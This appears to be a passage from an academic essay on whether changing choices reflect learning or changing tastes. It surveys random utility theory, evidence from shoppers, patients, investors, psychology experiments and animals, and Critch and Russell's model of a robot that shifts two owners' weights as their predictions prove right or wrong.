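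Researchers who fit statistical models to such records often start from one that excludes learners. The model adds a random amount to the value of every action, including putting off a decision. Frick and colleagues imagine a student with two PhD offers who can decide before or after the departments' visit days, and who will attend both visits either way. A learner would wait, since she loses nothing by waiting and may learn something from the visits. In the common model, she decides early more than half the time, because she gets the better of the two offers' random amounts when she chooses and prefers to get it sooner. If the random amounts are 1 or −1 with equal probability, the better of the two averages 0.5. If she also gives each period nine-tenths of the weight of the one before, this is worth 0.45 if she chooses next period and 0.405 if she waits until the period after.

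### When today's choice can change tomorrow's preference

In *Consumption Dependent Random Utility*, Turansick (2025) lets people's preferences change with what they choose, and gives habit and learning through experience as the two main reasons they might. Each person starts with a ranking of the options and chooses the highest-ranked one on the menu. She then draws a new ranking, with probabilities that may depend on both her old ranking and her choice. For every pair of menus A and B, the observer sees p(x, y, A, B), the share of people who choose x from A and then y from B. Turansick proves that some model of this kind fits these shares if and only if they satisfy two conditions.

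Under marginality, what people choose in the first week can't depend on what will be on sale in the second. Someone who plans ahead can violate it. Suppose a customer wants one carton of each kind of milk and would rather start with ordinary. She buys ordinary first if both kinds will be available next week, but organic first if she knows that only ordinary will be. Turansick also proves that if marginality holds, data from people who plan ahead always fit a model of people who don't. In that case, these data can't distinguish someone who foresees her habits from someone who doesn't, although the two differ in what they would commit to in advance.

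Complete monotonicity extends the principle that adding options can't make an existing option more popular. Define

q(x, y, A, B) = Σ (−1)ᵏ p(x, y, A′, B′)

where the sum is over all menus A′ that contain A and B′ that contain B, and k is the number of options they add in total. If the model is right, q is the share of people who choose x and then y from these menus, but would abandon x if the first menu gained any other option, and y if the second did. A share of people can't be negative, so q must be at least zero for every pair of options and menus.

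Turansick gives an example of people who break this condition because their self-control wears out, so they can resist cake once but not twice. Suppose 100 of them always choose fruit when there is no cake. If cake is added only to the second week's menu, all 100 still choose fruit both weeks. If cake was already on the first week's menu, adding it to the second reduces the number who choose fruit both weeks from 100 to zero. Under complete monotonicity, the drop must be at least as large when the first menu has no cake, because anyone who picks fruit when cake is available would also pick it when cake is not.

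Neither condition separates people whose choices change their tastes from people with lasting tastes, since the model allows for both. To separate them, the observer needs to vary the first menu. Suppose the milk shop sells only organic milk for a week and then goes back to selling both. Organic milk's share in the second week is 20 percent, as usual, if the customers have fixed tastes, and 65 percent if they are the ones who form habits. In general, if past consumption has no effect on tastes, overall second-week shares can't depend on the first week's menu. *Dynamic Random Choice* (Li 2021) studies this case for options without lotteries.

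Turansick's third condition, choice set independence, applies to the opposite extreme, in which only the first purchase matters. Among people who made the same first-week purchase, second-week choices must not depend on what else they could have bought in the first week.

Lasting tastes can violate this. Suppose half of a café's customers rank its coffees light, medium, dark, and the other half rank them dark, medium, light. On Monday the café has only light and medium, so the customers who buy medium are the ones who like dark best. If the café offers the same two coffees on Tuesday, they choose medium again. If the café had offered only medium and dark on Monday, the customers who bought medium would be the ones who like light best, and they would choose light over medium on Tuesday. Both groups drank medium on Monday, so drinking it can't explain why they choose differently on Tuesday.

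Real populations will probably show both effects. If 35 percent of the milk shop's customers buy organic milk after the week in which they had no alternative, the trial has added 15 points to the usual 20 percent. Among customers who chose organic milk voluntarily, 65 percent buy it again. The 30-point gap between the two groups is due to the tastes that made the voluntary buyers choose it in the first place.

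### Habit or learning by trying

Turansick's conditions can't show whether those 15 points come from habit or from learning. Some customers may have got used to organic milk, or some may have discovered that they like it. The model represents either change as a probability that someone who had one ranking before drinking the milk has another afterwards. If the probabilities are equal, habit and learning predict the same shares for every pair of menus, so no condition on the shares could separate them.

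The averaging condition can help, because it applies to learners however they get their information. Suppose the shop asks each customer which milk she wants this week and then, by lottery, gives some of them the other kind. Some customers will have asked for ordinary milk and got organic. If they asked for the milk they expected to like better, and weren't just avoiding or seeking an experiment, they can't all have been certain to prefer organic milk after trying it. So habit is the better explanation if all of them now choose organic milk, but if only some do, the cause could be either habit or learning.

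Prices would give a sharper test. Suppose customers who have never tried organic milk would pay an average of $2 for a carton next week, and the shop gives a random half of them a carton now. If those who get the carton are learners with accurate expectations, some will then offer more and some less, but their average will stay at $2, as long as a dollar is worth the same to them in both weeks. A rise to $2.30 would suggest that drinking the milk had strengthened their taste for it.

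It could also mean that they had been too pessimistic. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj 2018) shows how to check beliefs when the observer can see outcomes as well as choices. For example, suppose customers can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if a carton of organic milk stays fresh for a week. Those who care only about their average winnings will bet if they put the chance at 60 percent or more. If only 40 percent of the cartons they bet on stay fresh, their beliefs were wrong. With enough variation in the bets on offer, the observer can work out what people believed and how wrong they were.

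Duraj also allows people to learn about their tastes and about the world at the same time, as when a student finds out both which careers she would enjoy and which she could get into. An observer can then tell when someone has finished learning about her tastes, and in some cases which of two people learns faster. But the check on accuracy works only for facts the observer can verify, such as whether milk stayed fresh, and not for whether a customer was always going to like it. Duraj also assumes that people can't influence what they learn, so the method doesn't cover learning by trying.

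### Feedback from what an observer infers

Both habit and learning by trying start from what a person consumes. In an August 2026 paper, Pramanik studies another way past choices can affect later preferences. An analyst watches a public record, such as a history of trades, and infers how preferences are distributed in the population. In the model of Frick and colleagues, this inferred distribution affects no one. Pramanik lets it affect both what people want now and how their preferences develop.

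In Pramanik's example, investors choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Their trades reveal something about the market's mood, and the mood people infer from those trades changes the investors' own attitudes. Past purchases therefore affect later preferences through what people infer from them.

Pramanik proves that such feedback can produce choices that no dynamic random utility model fits. In these models, tastes change independently of choices. The mismatch arises if a change in the inferred distribution would alter either people's choices, with their underlying preferences held fixed, or how those preferences develop. The proof assumes that the choice data are rich enough to reveal any such difference. If neither effect exists, a dynamic random utility model fits.

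The theorem concerns what the analyst, or anyone else who can see the public record, infers, not what the chooser infers about a hidden state. It therefore doesn't separate learners from people whose tastes change. An investor with a fixed utility function might treat other people's purchases as evidence that the risky asset will do well. Her choices would then respond to the inferred distribution, and she would be learning. A coffee drinker might form a habit at home that no public record reflects, and the theorem wouldn't apply to her.

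The theorem also needs data that a trading record doesn't contain. In the model, the analyst always infers the correct distribution given the record, so there are no actual cases where the inferred distribution differs from the correct one. To see how people respond to the inferred distribution alone, someone would have to change it without changing the investors' preferences.

An experimenter could try this by showing similar investors different reports about the market's mood. If those who read the cheerful report bought more of the risky asset, they might have caught the mood or taken the report as evidence about returns. The experimenter could then repeat the test, but tell the investors that a coin toss had decided which report they got. A learner who believed this would ignore the report, because it would no longer be evidence.

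## Evidence from shoppers, investors, experiments and animals

### Groceries

Supermarket records are the closest real counterpart to the imaginary milk shop. Households are more likely to buy a brand of packaged goods if they have bought it before, and the earlier purchase itself seems to make them more likely to buy it again. In *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) tested whether the pattern could be due to selection, with households repeatedly buying brands they already preferred. The pattern remained when they allowed households' lasting tastes to differ in very flexible ways. Temporary changes in taste that spanned several shopping trips didn't explain it either.

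They considered three reasons why people keep buying the same brand. Buying a brand may make people like it more, which the researchers call loyalty. People may also want to avoid the effort of searching for alternatives, or they may have learned from using the brand how good it is. The data fit loyalty but not search or learning.

Loyalty should keep influencing purchases after learning has stopped. A household learns a lot about a new margarine from the first tub and almost nothing from the fiftieth. If the latest purchase still makes the next one more likely after fifty tubs, learning about the margarine isn't the reason. The difference matters to firms because a discount that relies on loyalty can win repeat purchases from anyone, while one meant to teach people about a brand is wasted on those who already know it.

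The size of the loyalty effect is less certain than its existence. The first purchase in a household's record depends on earlier purchases that nobody recorded. Suppose that first recorded purchase is organic milk. The household probably likes organic milk more than most households do, and an analyst who treats the purchase as random will attribute some of this liking to habit. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2020), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, found that common ways of handling this problem can make the estimated effect wrong by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even in fairly long records. Their method treats the unrecorded starting points as unknowns to estimate and assumes that the market has reached a steady state.

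That assumption is reasonable for the mature products that most of these studies use. But shoppers who have known the brands for years did their learning before the record began, so we can infer little about learning in general from the grocery evidence.

### Prescriptions

Patients starting a new drug have more to learn. Crawford and Shum (2005), in *Uncertainty and Learning in Pharmaceutical Demand*, followed 34,972 patients in Rome who started anti-ulcer drugs between mid-1990 and the end of 1992. The market leader, ranitidine, accounted for 64 percent of prescriptions, and 94 percent of patients who received it at one prescription received it again at the next.

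The timing of the switches suggests learning. Among patients who received eight prescriptions, 10 percent changed drug at the second prescription, 8.8 percent at the third and 3.1 percent at the fourth. The rate then rose to between 5.7 and 10 percent. Crawford and Shum interpret the early switches as experiments, since trying a drug is most useful when a patient knows least and has the most treatment ahead. The later switches could come from patients who had tried a drug for long enough to judge it and were dissatisfied. Crawford and Shum call this evidence merely suggestive, and it excludes most patients, because 54 percent received only one prescription.

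They then built a learning model in which each drug has a fixed effect on each patient's symptoms and another on the patient's chance of recovery. Neither the doctor nor the patient knows these effects, but each prescription gives a noisy signal of them. The model treats doctor and patient as one decision-maker who updates by Bayes' rule.

For a patient with a mild illness, the first prescription reduces the estimated variance of beliefs about how well ranitidine relieves symptoms by more than two-thirds, from 2.48 to 0.70.

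The estimates also imply that patients dislike risk, which makes learning look a lot like loyalty. In the model, a drug with expected effect μ, and variance V in the patient's beliefs about that effect, is worth as much to her as a certain effect of

μ − (r/2)(V + s²)

where r measures her dislike of risk and s² is the ordinary variation from one prescription to the next. The estimate of r is 0.99. If the drug works exactly as well as she expected, μ doesn't change, but V falls by 1.78, so the drug becomes worth about 0.88 more to her. That is roughly twice the average difference in symptom relief between ranitidine and famotidine, a rival drug, for patients with mild illness.

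The averaging condition still holds even though the drug gains value without any good news, because some patients will be badly disappointed, and a person who dislikes risk gives a bad result more weight. On these figures, about three-quarters of first-time users would rate ranitidine more highly for symptom relief after one prescription than before. The other quarter would rate it lower, and measured in expected utility, their losses would exactly balance the gains. So most patients can grow attached to the first drug they try even if all of them are learning from experience.

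Crawford and Shum also simulated what patients would do if they knew from the start how each drug would affect them. The share of prescriptions going to ranitidine, the leading drug, fell from 60 percent to 22 percent, and the average number of different drugs per patient rose from 1.4 to 1.9. Much of patients' apparent attachment to ranitidine came from their uncertainty about the other drugs.

For this question, the study's weakness is that its model leaves out habit. If doctors tend to repeat the last prescription out of habit, the model's estimates will reflect it as reduced uncertainty, dislike of risk or a good initial diagnosis. The model also assumes that doctors start with accurate expectations about the established drugs, in order to distinguish dislike of risk from a run of pleasant surprises. The amount of learning needed to explain the prescriptions is believable, but the estimates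 don't show that learning explains them better than habit does.

Crawford and Shum relaxed the assumption of accurate expectations for omeprazole, a new type of drug that entered the market in 1990. They estimated that doctors' opinion of its power to cure rose over the next two and a half years. This steady rise doesn't rule out learning, as a predictable drift would, because every doctor was learning about the same drug, perhaps from the same journals and conferences. The same good news moved all their opinions together, and from a single drug we can't tell whether they should have expected it.

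### Investors

Malmendier and Nagel (2011), in *Depression Babies*, tested the common belief that people who lived through the Great Depression remained wary of shares for life. They used surveys of American households' finances from 1960 to 2007. For each household they calculated a weighted average of stock market returns over its lifetime, according to *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking* (2009), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary.

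Malmendier and Nagel found that people who had lived through low stock returns said they were less willing to take financial risks. They were also less likely to own shares, and those who did kept a smaller part of their savings in them. The comparison controls for age, survey year and household characteristics, so the differences don't simply reflect caution in old age or a bad year that everyone had just been through. Recent returns mattered most, but returns early in life still had an influence several decades later. These results can explain why few young households owned shares in the early 1980s, after the poor returns of the 1970s, and why many did in the late 1990s.

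Someone who learned only from her own lifetime would behave rather like this. Suppose the weight she gives each year's return falls in a straight line from the latest year back to the year of her birth. The latest year then has a weight of 6.5 percent for a 30-year-old and 3.3 percent for a 60-year-old. If shares return 40 percentage points less than usual that year, the younger person's average falls by 2.6 points and the older person's by 1.3. Giving recent years more weight can also be sensible if the market's prospects change over time and old returns have become a poor guide.

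But histories of the stock market record the returns of the 1930s, so a Bayesian born in 1960 can learn as much about what shares paid as one who lived through the decade. If both trust the record and started with the same beliefs, they should now agree. The learning account holds only if people ignore the record, distrust it, or learned something from the crash that isn't in it, such as how badly they sleep when their savings are falling.

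Choices alone can't show whether poor returns changed people's beliefs or their attitude to risk. In a standard textbook model, the share of wealth that an investor puts into stocks is

expected return above a safe asset / (risk aversion × variance of returns)

With an expected extra return of 6 percent, risk aversion of 2.5 and a variance of 0.04, an investor puts 60 percent of her money into stocks. A crash might lower her expected extra return to 4 percent, or raise her risk aversion to 3.75. Either change reduces the share to 40 percent.

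Malmendier and Nagel therefore also looked at what people said they expected, and found that those with worse experiences were more pessimistic about future stock returns, so beliefs do seem to be part of the explanation. They also found that people who had lived through low bond returns were less likely to own bonds. This too suggests a role for beliefs, because a general loss of nerve wouldn't be so closely matched to the asset that had done badly. The answers about willingness to take risks are harder to interpret. A person might call herself unwilling because she has become more timid, or because she no longer thinks that risk pays.

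*What makes depression babies different*, an experimental study, tried to separate the two explanations by varying how people experienced the same market crash. Some participants invested through it, and others learned about it from graphs. All of them then made investment decisions and were paid for accurate predictions of the market's value. Those who had invested through the crash took less risk afterwards, but the researchers detected no matching change in their expectations or risk preferences.

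If the graphs conveyed everything relevant, this result counts against learning about the market as the explanation, because the two groups had the same information and behaved differently. It also gives little support to a change in risk attitudes. A change in beliefs or risk attitudes may have been too small to detect, or the measures may have missed what affected people's choices. For example, someone can predict the market correctly and report a normal appetite for risk, but still hesitate to press the button that lost her money last time.

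### When beliefs move too much

Repeated reports of people's beliefs allow a sharper test of Bayes' rule. An investor who thinks a crash is likely on Monday, unlikely on Tuesday and likely again on Wednesday has changed her mind a lot without becoming more certain. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this observation into a statistical test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021).

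Let pₜ be a person's probability at time t that some statement is true. They measure how far her beliefs move by adding up the squared changes, and her uncertainty at any time by p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.5 and zero when she is certain. For a Bayesian with accurate expectations, the two are linked:

average of Σ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)² = average of [p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)]

where p₀ is the first belief and p_T the last. Movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty.

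The proof uses only the averaging condition, which means that in a single step from p₀ to p₁, p₁ equals p₀ on average. The average squared change is therefore the average of p₁², minus p₀². The average fall in uncertainty is (p₀ − p₀²) minus the average of (p₁ − p₁²). Here p₀ cancels with the average of p₁, which leaves the same quantity. Adding up the steps gives the formula.

For example, before the diner's first visit to the new restaurant, her probability that it was good was 0.5. The visit had a 45 percent chance of lowering it to 0.22 and a 55 percent chance of raising it to 0.73, so the average squared change is about 0.063. Her uncertainty was 0.25 before the meal and averages 0.187 after it, which is also a fall of 0.063.

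This test can reject explanations that a single record of choices could not. The diner who alternated between a restaurant and the canteen had a belief that swung between 0.6 and 0.3, and each swing adds 0.09 to the movement. But someone who starts at 0.6 has only 0.24 of uncertainty, so her total movement can't average more than 0.24, however long she continues. Twenty-seven swings would add up to 2.43, just over ten times that limit, and the beliefs of a Bayesian with accurate expectations would move that much at most one time in ten. If a whole group of diners reported such swings, we could reject the explanation.

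We would expect people who overreact to each piece of news to show excess movement, meaning that their beliefs shift more than the fall in their uncertainty can justify. Too little movement, given how certain people end up, suggests that they grew confident without enough evidence. Augenblick and Rabin found excess movement in individual people's forecasts.

That finding rejects the joint assumption that people follow Bayes' rule and have accurate expectations. Molavi's results imply that a Bayesian who was wrong about how often each signal arrives could also revise her beliefs too much. The test also doesn't measure taste. A person can overreact to news about share prices and still have a fixed utility function. Her choices would then change because of her beliefs, even though she doesn't learn as a Bayesian would.

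### Does choosing a thing make people like it?

Investors and patients receive something after they choose, but in a long line of psychological experiments people only make the choice. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked people to rate a set of items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tended to rise and the rejected item's to fall. Psychologists call this widening gap the spread, and they usually explain it by cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uncomfortable about having turned down something good and so come to think less of it. If so, the choice would have changed their tastes without giving them any news about either item.

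Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that people whose tastes never change can produce the same result. Ratings are imprecise, so a choice gives the experimenter more information about what the person already liked.

Suppose everyone rates two posters at 5, but half actually like the first at 6 and the second at 4, and the other half the reverse. When asked to choose, 80 percent pick the poster they prefer. Everyone then rates the posters again, this time accurately on average. The chosen poster is now rated higher than the rejected one by an average of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 points. The gap was zero in the first ratings, so the experimenter measures a spread of 1.2 points, although nobody's liking for either poster has changed.

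The same mistake can affect choices. In a 2007 study by Egan, Santos and Bloom, four-year-olds who had just turned down one of two equally rated stickers were offered the rejected sticker or a third one that they had rated the same. Only 37 percent took the rejected sticker, against 53 percent of children who hadn't made the first choice. This could happen without any new dislike of the rejected sticker. Three items can stand in six orders of preference, but if a child picks A over B, only three remain: A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B. C is above B in two of these. So if children's preferences were strict and fixed and they always followed them, a third would choose B, and that is the figure to compare with the result, not 50 percent.

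Chen and Risen addressed this problem by changing the order of the steps. They asked 80 students to rank 15 art prints. Half then chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth, and ranked all the prints again. The others ranked the prints twice before choosing, so their choice couldn't have affected either ranking. The spread was 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

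They also applied a common older analysis to these data, dropping everyone who chose the lower-ranked print and comparing the rest with the whole control group. This produced a statistically significant effect of choosing, although the fairer comparison had not.

In a second study, with 100 students who were told they would receive the print they chose, the spreads were 1.94 and 0.94. The difference of one place fell just short of statistical significance. Chen and Risen concluded that any test for a change of preference has to account for what choices reveal about existing preferences, and left open whether choosing also changes them.

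Their claim that fixed preferences always produce a positive spread in Brehm's design was too strong. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found an error in the proof and a counterexample. The average spread can be negative if the first ratings are far apart. Suppose someone first rates two posters at 7 and 3, but her true ratings are 6 and 4, and she gives those the second time. If she chooses the better poster, as she does nine times in ten, the gap shrinks from 4 to 2 and the spread is −2. If she chooses the other, the spread is +2. The average is −1.6.

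Alós-Ferrer and Shi do prove the theorem for items with equal first ratings, like the two posters in the example. They agree that Brehm's design is flawed, but they think decades of consistently positive results still carry some information, because the flaw alone needn't have produced them. This is a fair point about the theorem, but experimenters have usually offered people close choices, and the bias is positive for such choices in Alós-Ferrer and Shi's own simulations.

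Later experiments avoid the flaw and still find an effect. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 of them, with 2,191 participants, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and they found no sign that unpublished failures had inflated it. Choosing an item seems to raise a person's opinion of it relative to the one she turned down.

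One exception is an economics paper, *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021). It reports a large, preregistered online experiment on decisions about risk, with real incentives. The experiment tested for a "mere choice effect", in which choosing something makes it more desirable even if the choice was uninformative, and found no support for it.

### Learning about oneself from a choice

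The remaining effect might still be learning, with the person's own taste as the hidden state. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in 1967 that people work out what they like partly by watching what they do. His self-perception theory predicts the same widening gap as dissonance theory, but without assuming that people feel any discomfort.

A Bayesian could learn about her preferences from her own choices. Suppose a woman thinks each of two prints is equally likely to be her favourite, and knows that when she has to choose quickly, she picks her favourite 80 percent of the time. After she picks the first print, she should believe with probability 0.8 that it is her favourite, so she now rates it above the second. The averaging condition holds because beforehand she thought she was equally likely to pick either. An observer who sorts people by what they chose will always see the chosen item's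 rating rise, but no particular print's rating rises on average.

This works only if her choice draws on something she hadn't already taken into account. If she chose the first print because she remembered giving it a higher rating, she learns nothing new from the choice, and raising the rating again would count the same evidence twice. So self-inference should be weakest for things people know well and can describe precisely. That may help explain Alós-Ferrer and Granic's result. A person who knows the odds and prizes of a gamble has less to discover about it than about a painting, and a learner shouldn't respond at all to a choice she knows is uninformative.

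One of the designs that avoids the flaw can't separate the two theories. Alós-Ferrer and Shi describe a 2010 experiment by Sharot and colleagues in which participants believed they had made choices that the experimenters had actually fixed. Their ratings still shifted in favour of the "chosen" items. Since the choices were fixed in advance, they couldn't have revealed anyone's existing tastes. But participants who thought the choices were their own had a reason to draw conclusions from them, so they would have been learning from false evidence.

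A better test would check whether choosing makes people's ratings more accurate. If choosing teaches people what they like, their ratings after a choice should predict their later enjoyment better than their earlier ratings did, and the improvement should be larger than if they had rated the options twice without choosing. If they are talking themselves into a decision, their ratings will move further apart without predicting enjoyment any better. An effect of 0.40 standard deviations fits either account, because it measures how far ratings move, not whether they become more accurate.

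### Food that animals met when they were hungry

Experimenters can't ask animals what they expect, but they can control nearly everything the animals have experienced. Lorena Pompilio, Alex Kacelnik and Spence Behmer gave locusts grass flavoured with peppermint when the insects were hungry and with lemon when they were less hungry. According to *Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches* (2006), a news report on the work, the locusts later behaved as if the peppermint grass were better. The preference reversed when the researchers swapped the flavours, so it didn't come from a natural liking for peppermint.

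Pompilio and Kacelnik report in *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice* that starlings do this too. When two sources gave identical food, the birds preferred the one they had used when hungrier, whether or not they were hungry when tested. They could even prefer a source that made them wait longer for food.

An animal that was learning about the food itself shouldn't behave this way. Suppose the benefit of a mouthful is its nourishment times the animal's need, and both grasses contain 2 units of nourishment. The locust gains 10 from eating peppermint grass when its need is 5, and 4 from eating lemon grass when its need is 2. If it keeps track of its hunger, it can divide each gain by its need at the time and find that the two grasses are equally nourishing. At any later meal they are worth the same, since its need will be the same whichever it eats. A locust that remembers only the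 gains will choose peppermint.

Kacelnik calls this state-dependent valuation and describes it as a kind of learning in which what the animals learn depends on their condition as well as on the food. Hunger at the first meal is an internal state that has since passed, but it still affects choice through memory. This is learning in the everyday sense, though whether it fits the learning account depends on what the animal is learning about.

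Aw, Holbrook and colleagues (2009), in *State-dependent valuation learning in fish*, found that banded tetras, a small freshwater fish, similarly preferred stimuli they associated with greater past hunger. The researchers discuss the proposal that animals learn both an option's physical properties and how much it benefited them in the state they were in. The hidden state could then be the benefit that a source usually brings. If an animal in the wild tends to be hungry when it meets one food and well fed when it meets another, the past benefit of each food is a good forecast of its next benefit. The experiment offers both foods at the same level of hunger, so an animal that relies on past benefit will make mistakes.

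A locust that remembers its own hunger poorly could also be a Bayesian with too simple a model. It would treat each gain as a noisy signal of the food's quality and attribute any effect of hunger to chance. Under this model, a gain of 10 is real evidence that peppermint is better. The inference is wrong only because the experimenter arranged for hunger to favour peppermint every time.

Experimenters could test this version by feeding the locust both grasses many times at the same level of hunger. The gains would then be equal, so a learner's preference for peppermint should shrink towards zero. If the preference instead stays just as strong, the first encounter has left the animal with a lasting taste for peppermint.

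Differences in hunger can also mislead experimenters. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik argue in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* that some seemingly irrational choices by starlings arise because the birds are in different states in different parts of an experiment. If one set of options leaves the birds better fed than another, their choices may shift for that reason alone. To find out what an animal has learned, experimenters therefore have to control its hunger both when it first encounters a food and when it chooses.

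## Groups whose members hold different beliefs

The preferences of a couple, a company or a committee can change because the members have learned something, or because influence has moved from one member to another. The simplest model of a group leaves out shifts of influence by giving each member a fixed weight. The group then chooses the option with the highest weighted sum of its members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

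Suppose a couple are choosing between a house by the sea and a flat in town, and they give her wishes a weight of 0.7 and his a weight of 0.3. The house is worth 1 to her and 0 to him, and the flat is worth 0 to her and 1 to him, so the house scores 0.7 and the flat 0.3. Now suppose a woman who lives alone is choosing between the same two homes and isn't sure which would suit her. If she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the house would, its expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. She makes the same calculation as the couple and also chooses the house.

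After a dull fortnight at the coast, the single woman may lower her probability to 0.4 and choose the flat. The couple negotiated their weights, and it isn't obvious why a dull fortnight should make them renegotiate. A group with given weights therefore resembles an uncertain individual at any one moment, but the resemblance lasts only if the weights change in response to evidence as probabilities do.

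### A bet on a cake

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that a group's weights should move in this way when its members disagree about facts. The group is a set of people, companies or states that share one agent, such as a robot or a corporation.

In their example, Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, which their robot will divide. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0, and neither cares what colour it is. But Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake evenly, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so before the cake arrives they both prefer this bet to an even split.

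A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r). Whatever the cake's colour, the robot therefore gives everything to Alice if r is above 2/3, gives everything to Bob if r is below 1/3, and splits the cake if r is in between. If r is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two divisions tie and the robot could choose between them by colour, but then either Alice or Bob would expect at most 20.

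Suppose instead that the robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the colour it sees. If both weights start at 0.5 and the cake is red, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. If the cake is green, the scores for Alice and Bob are swapped, so the robot carries out the bet in both cases.

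Not every disagreement leads to a bet under this rule. If Alice and Bob were each only 60 percent sure, a red cake would move the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would still split it. They would both prefer the split, since the bet would be worth only 18 to each of them. The result also depends on the starting weights. If Alice is 90 percent sure of red but starts with a weight of only 0.1, a red cake raises her weight to 0.5, and she gets half the cake.

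### Why the rule works

A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history. It is Pareto optimal if no other policy would raise one member's expected utility without lowering another's, where each member calculates expected utility using their own beliefs.

Critch and Russell proved that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it is the best policy for a single imaginary agent who faces either Alice's decision problem or Bob's. A weighted coin toss at the start decides which problem the agent faces, and the agent never sees the result. In each problem, the world works as that person believes and that person's utility counts.

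1. Plot each policy as a point, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. Since the agent may choose between policies at random before it starts, the points fill a polygon with no dents.
2. A Pareto optimal policy lies on the upper right edge of the polygon, where a straight line can touch the polygon without cutting it. The slope of this line gives the weights w₁ and w₂ for which the policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]. This sum is also the agent's expected utility if the coin picks Alice's problem with probability w₁ and Bob's with probability w₂.
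3. As the agent acts and observes, it applies Bayes' rule to the coin. After actions a and observations o, it therefore chooses whatever maximises

w₁P₁(o | a)E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂P₂(o | a)E₂[U₂ | o, a]

The agent uses Alice's beliefs to judge what serves Alice's interests, and Bob's beliefs to judge what serves Bob's. It multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person's beliefs assign to what the agent saw, given what it did, so the agent's own actions don't count as evidence for either person's beliefs.

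Critch and Russell allow weights of zero, which makes the theorem slightly too broad. If Bob's weight is zero, a policy that wastes his share of something Alice doesn't want counts as optimal. The equivalence is exact if both weights are positive.

If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, every observation multiplies both their weights by the same number, so the ratio between them never changes. Harsanyi's fixed sum covers this case. The group's choices may still change as it learns about the world, but each member's share of influence stays the same.

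The theorem applies only to disagreement that remains after discussion. When Alice hears that Bob is 90 percent sure of green, she may doubt her own opinion, so Critch and Russell assume that each member knows what the other believes and no longer wants to revise their own beliefs. The members must also keep to the policy after they know who has won, even though Bob would prefer to renegotiate once the cake turns out to be red.

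### What the weights mean

Critch and Russell describe the process as "algebraically similar to, but meaningfully different from, Bayesian updating". *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, makes the same distinction. After a red cake, the imaginary agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to the coin having picked Alice's problem, but nobody actually tossed a coin. The starting weight of 0.5 might reflect a bargain between Alice and Bob. The red cake is evidence that Alice was better at predicting its colour, not that she enjoys cake more or deserves more of it.

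The weights satisfy the averaging condition only under probabilities that neither Alice nor Bob holds. The imaginary agent thinks red and green are equally likely, so it expects Alice's weight to average 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as at the start. But Alice expects it to average 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and Bob expects the same of his own weight, though they can't both be right.

Still, the robot's choices fit a learning account. A father might know that it is either Alice's birthday or Bob's, but have forgotten which. He cares only about how much the birthday child enjoys the cake, and he knows that the bakery sends the right cake nine times in ten, red for Alice and green for Bob. He would divide every cake exactly as the robot does. An observer who saw only who got the cake couldn't tell whether the one dividing it was learning about a real fact, like the father, or settling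 a bet, like the robot.

### Pooling beliefs and values separately

A group could instead combine its members' beliefs into one belief and their utilities into one utility function, and maximise expected utility. If Alice and Bob take simple averages, the group thinks red and green equally likely. It values a whole cake for either of them at 15 and an even split at 20. It therefore splits the cake, although both of them would rather bet.

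Other ways of combining members' beliefs and values don't solve the problem. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) assume that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. They also assume that the group adopts any belief all its members share, and that its choices are always Pareto optimal. They prove that one member must then dictate the group's beliefs.

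In *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, Mongin (1995) reached similar conclusions using Savage's theory, in which people's preferences reveal both their probabilities and their utilities. If the group must be indifferent whenever all its members are, some form of dictatorship follows. If the group must also prefer an option whenever some members prefer it and none oppose it, no solution exists unless the members have the same probabilities or the same utilities. These results assume that the members' attitudes are sufficiently independent of one another, and Mongin found exceptions when they aren't.

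The robot seems to do what these theorems rule out, since it serves both members, respects their unanimous preferences and acts like a single Bayesian. Its scores for each division show how it does this when both weights start at 0.5.

| | Red cake | Green cake |
|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 27 | 3 |
| Even split | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 3 | 27 |

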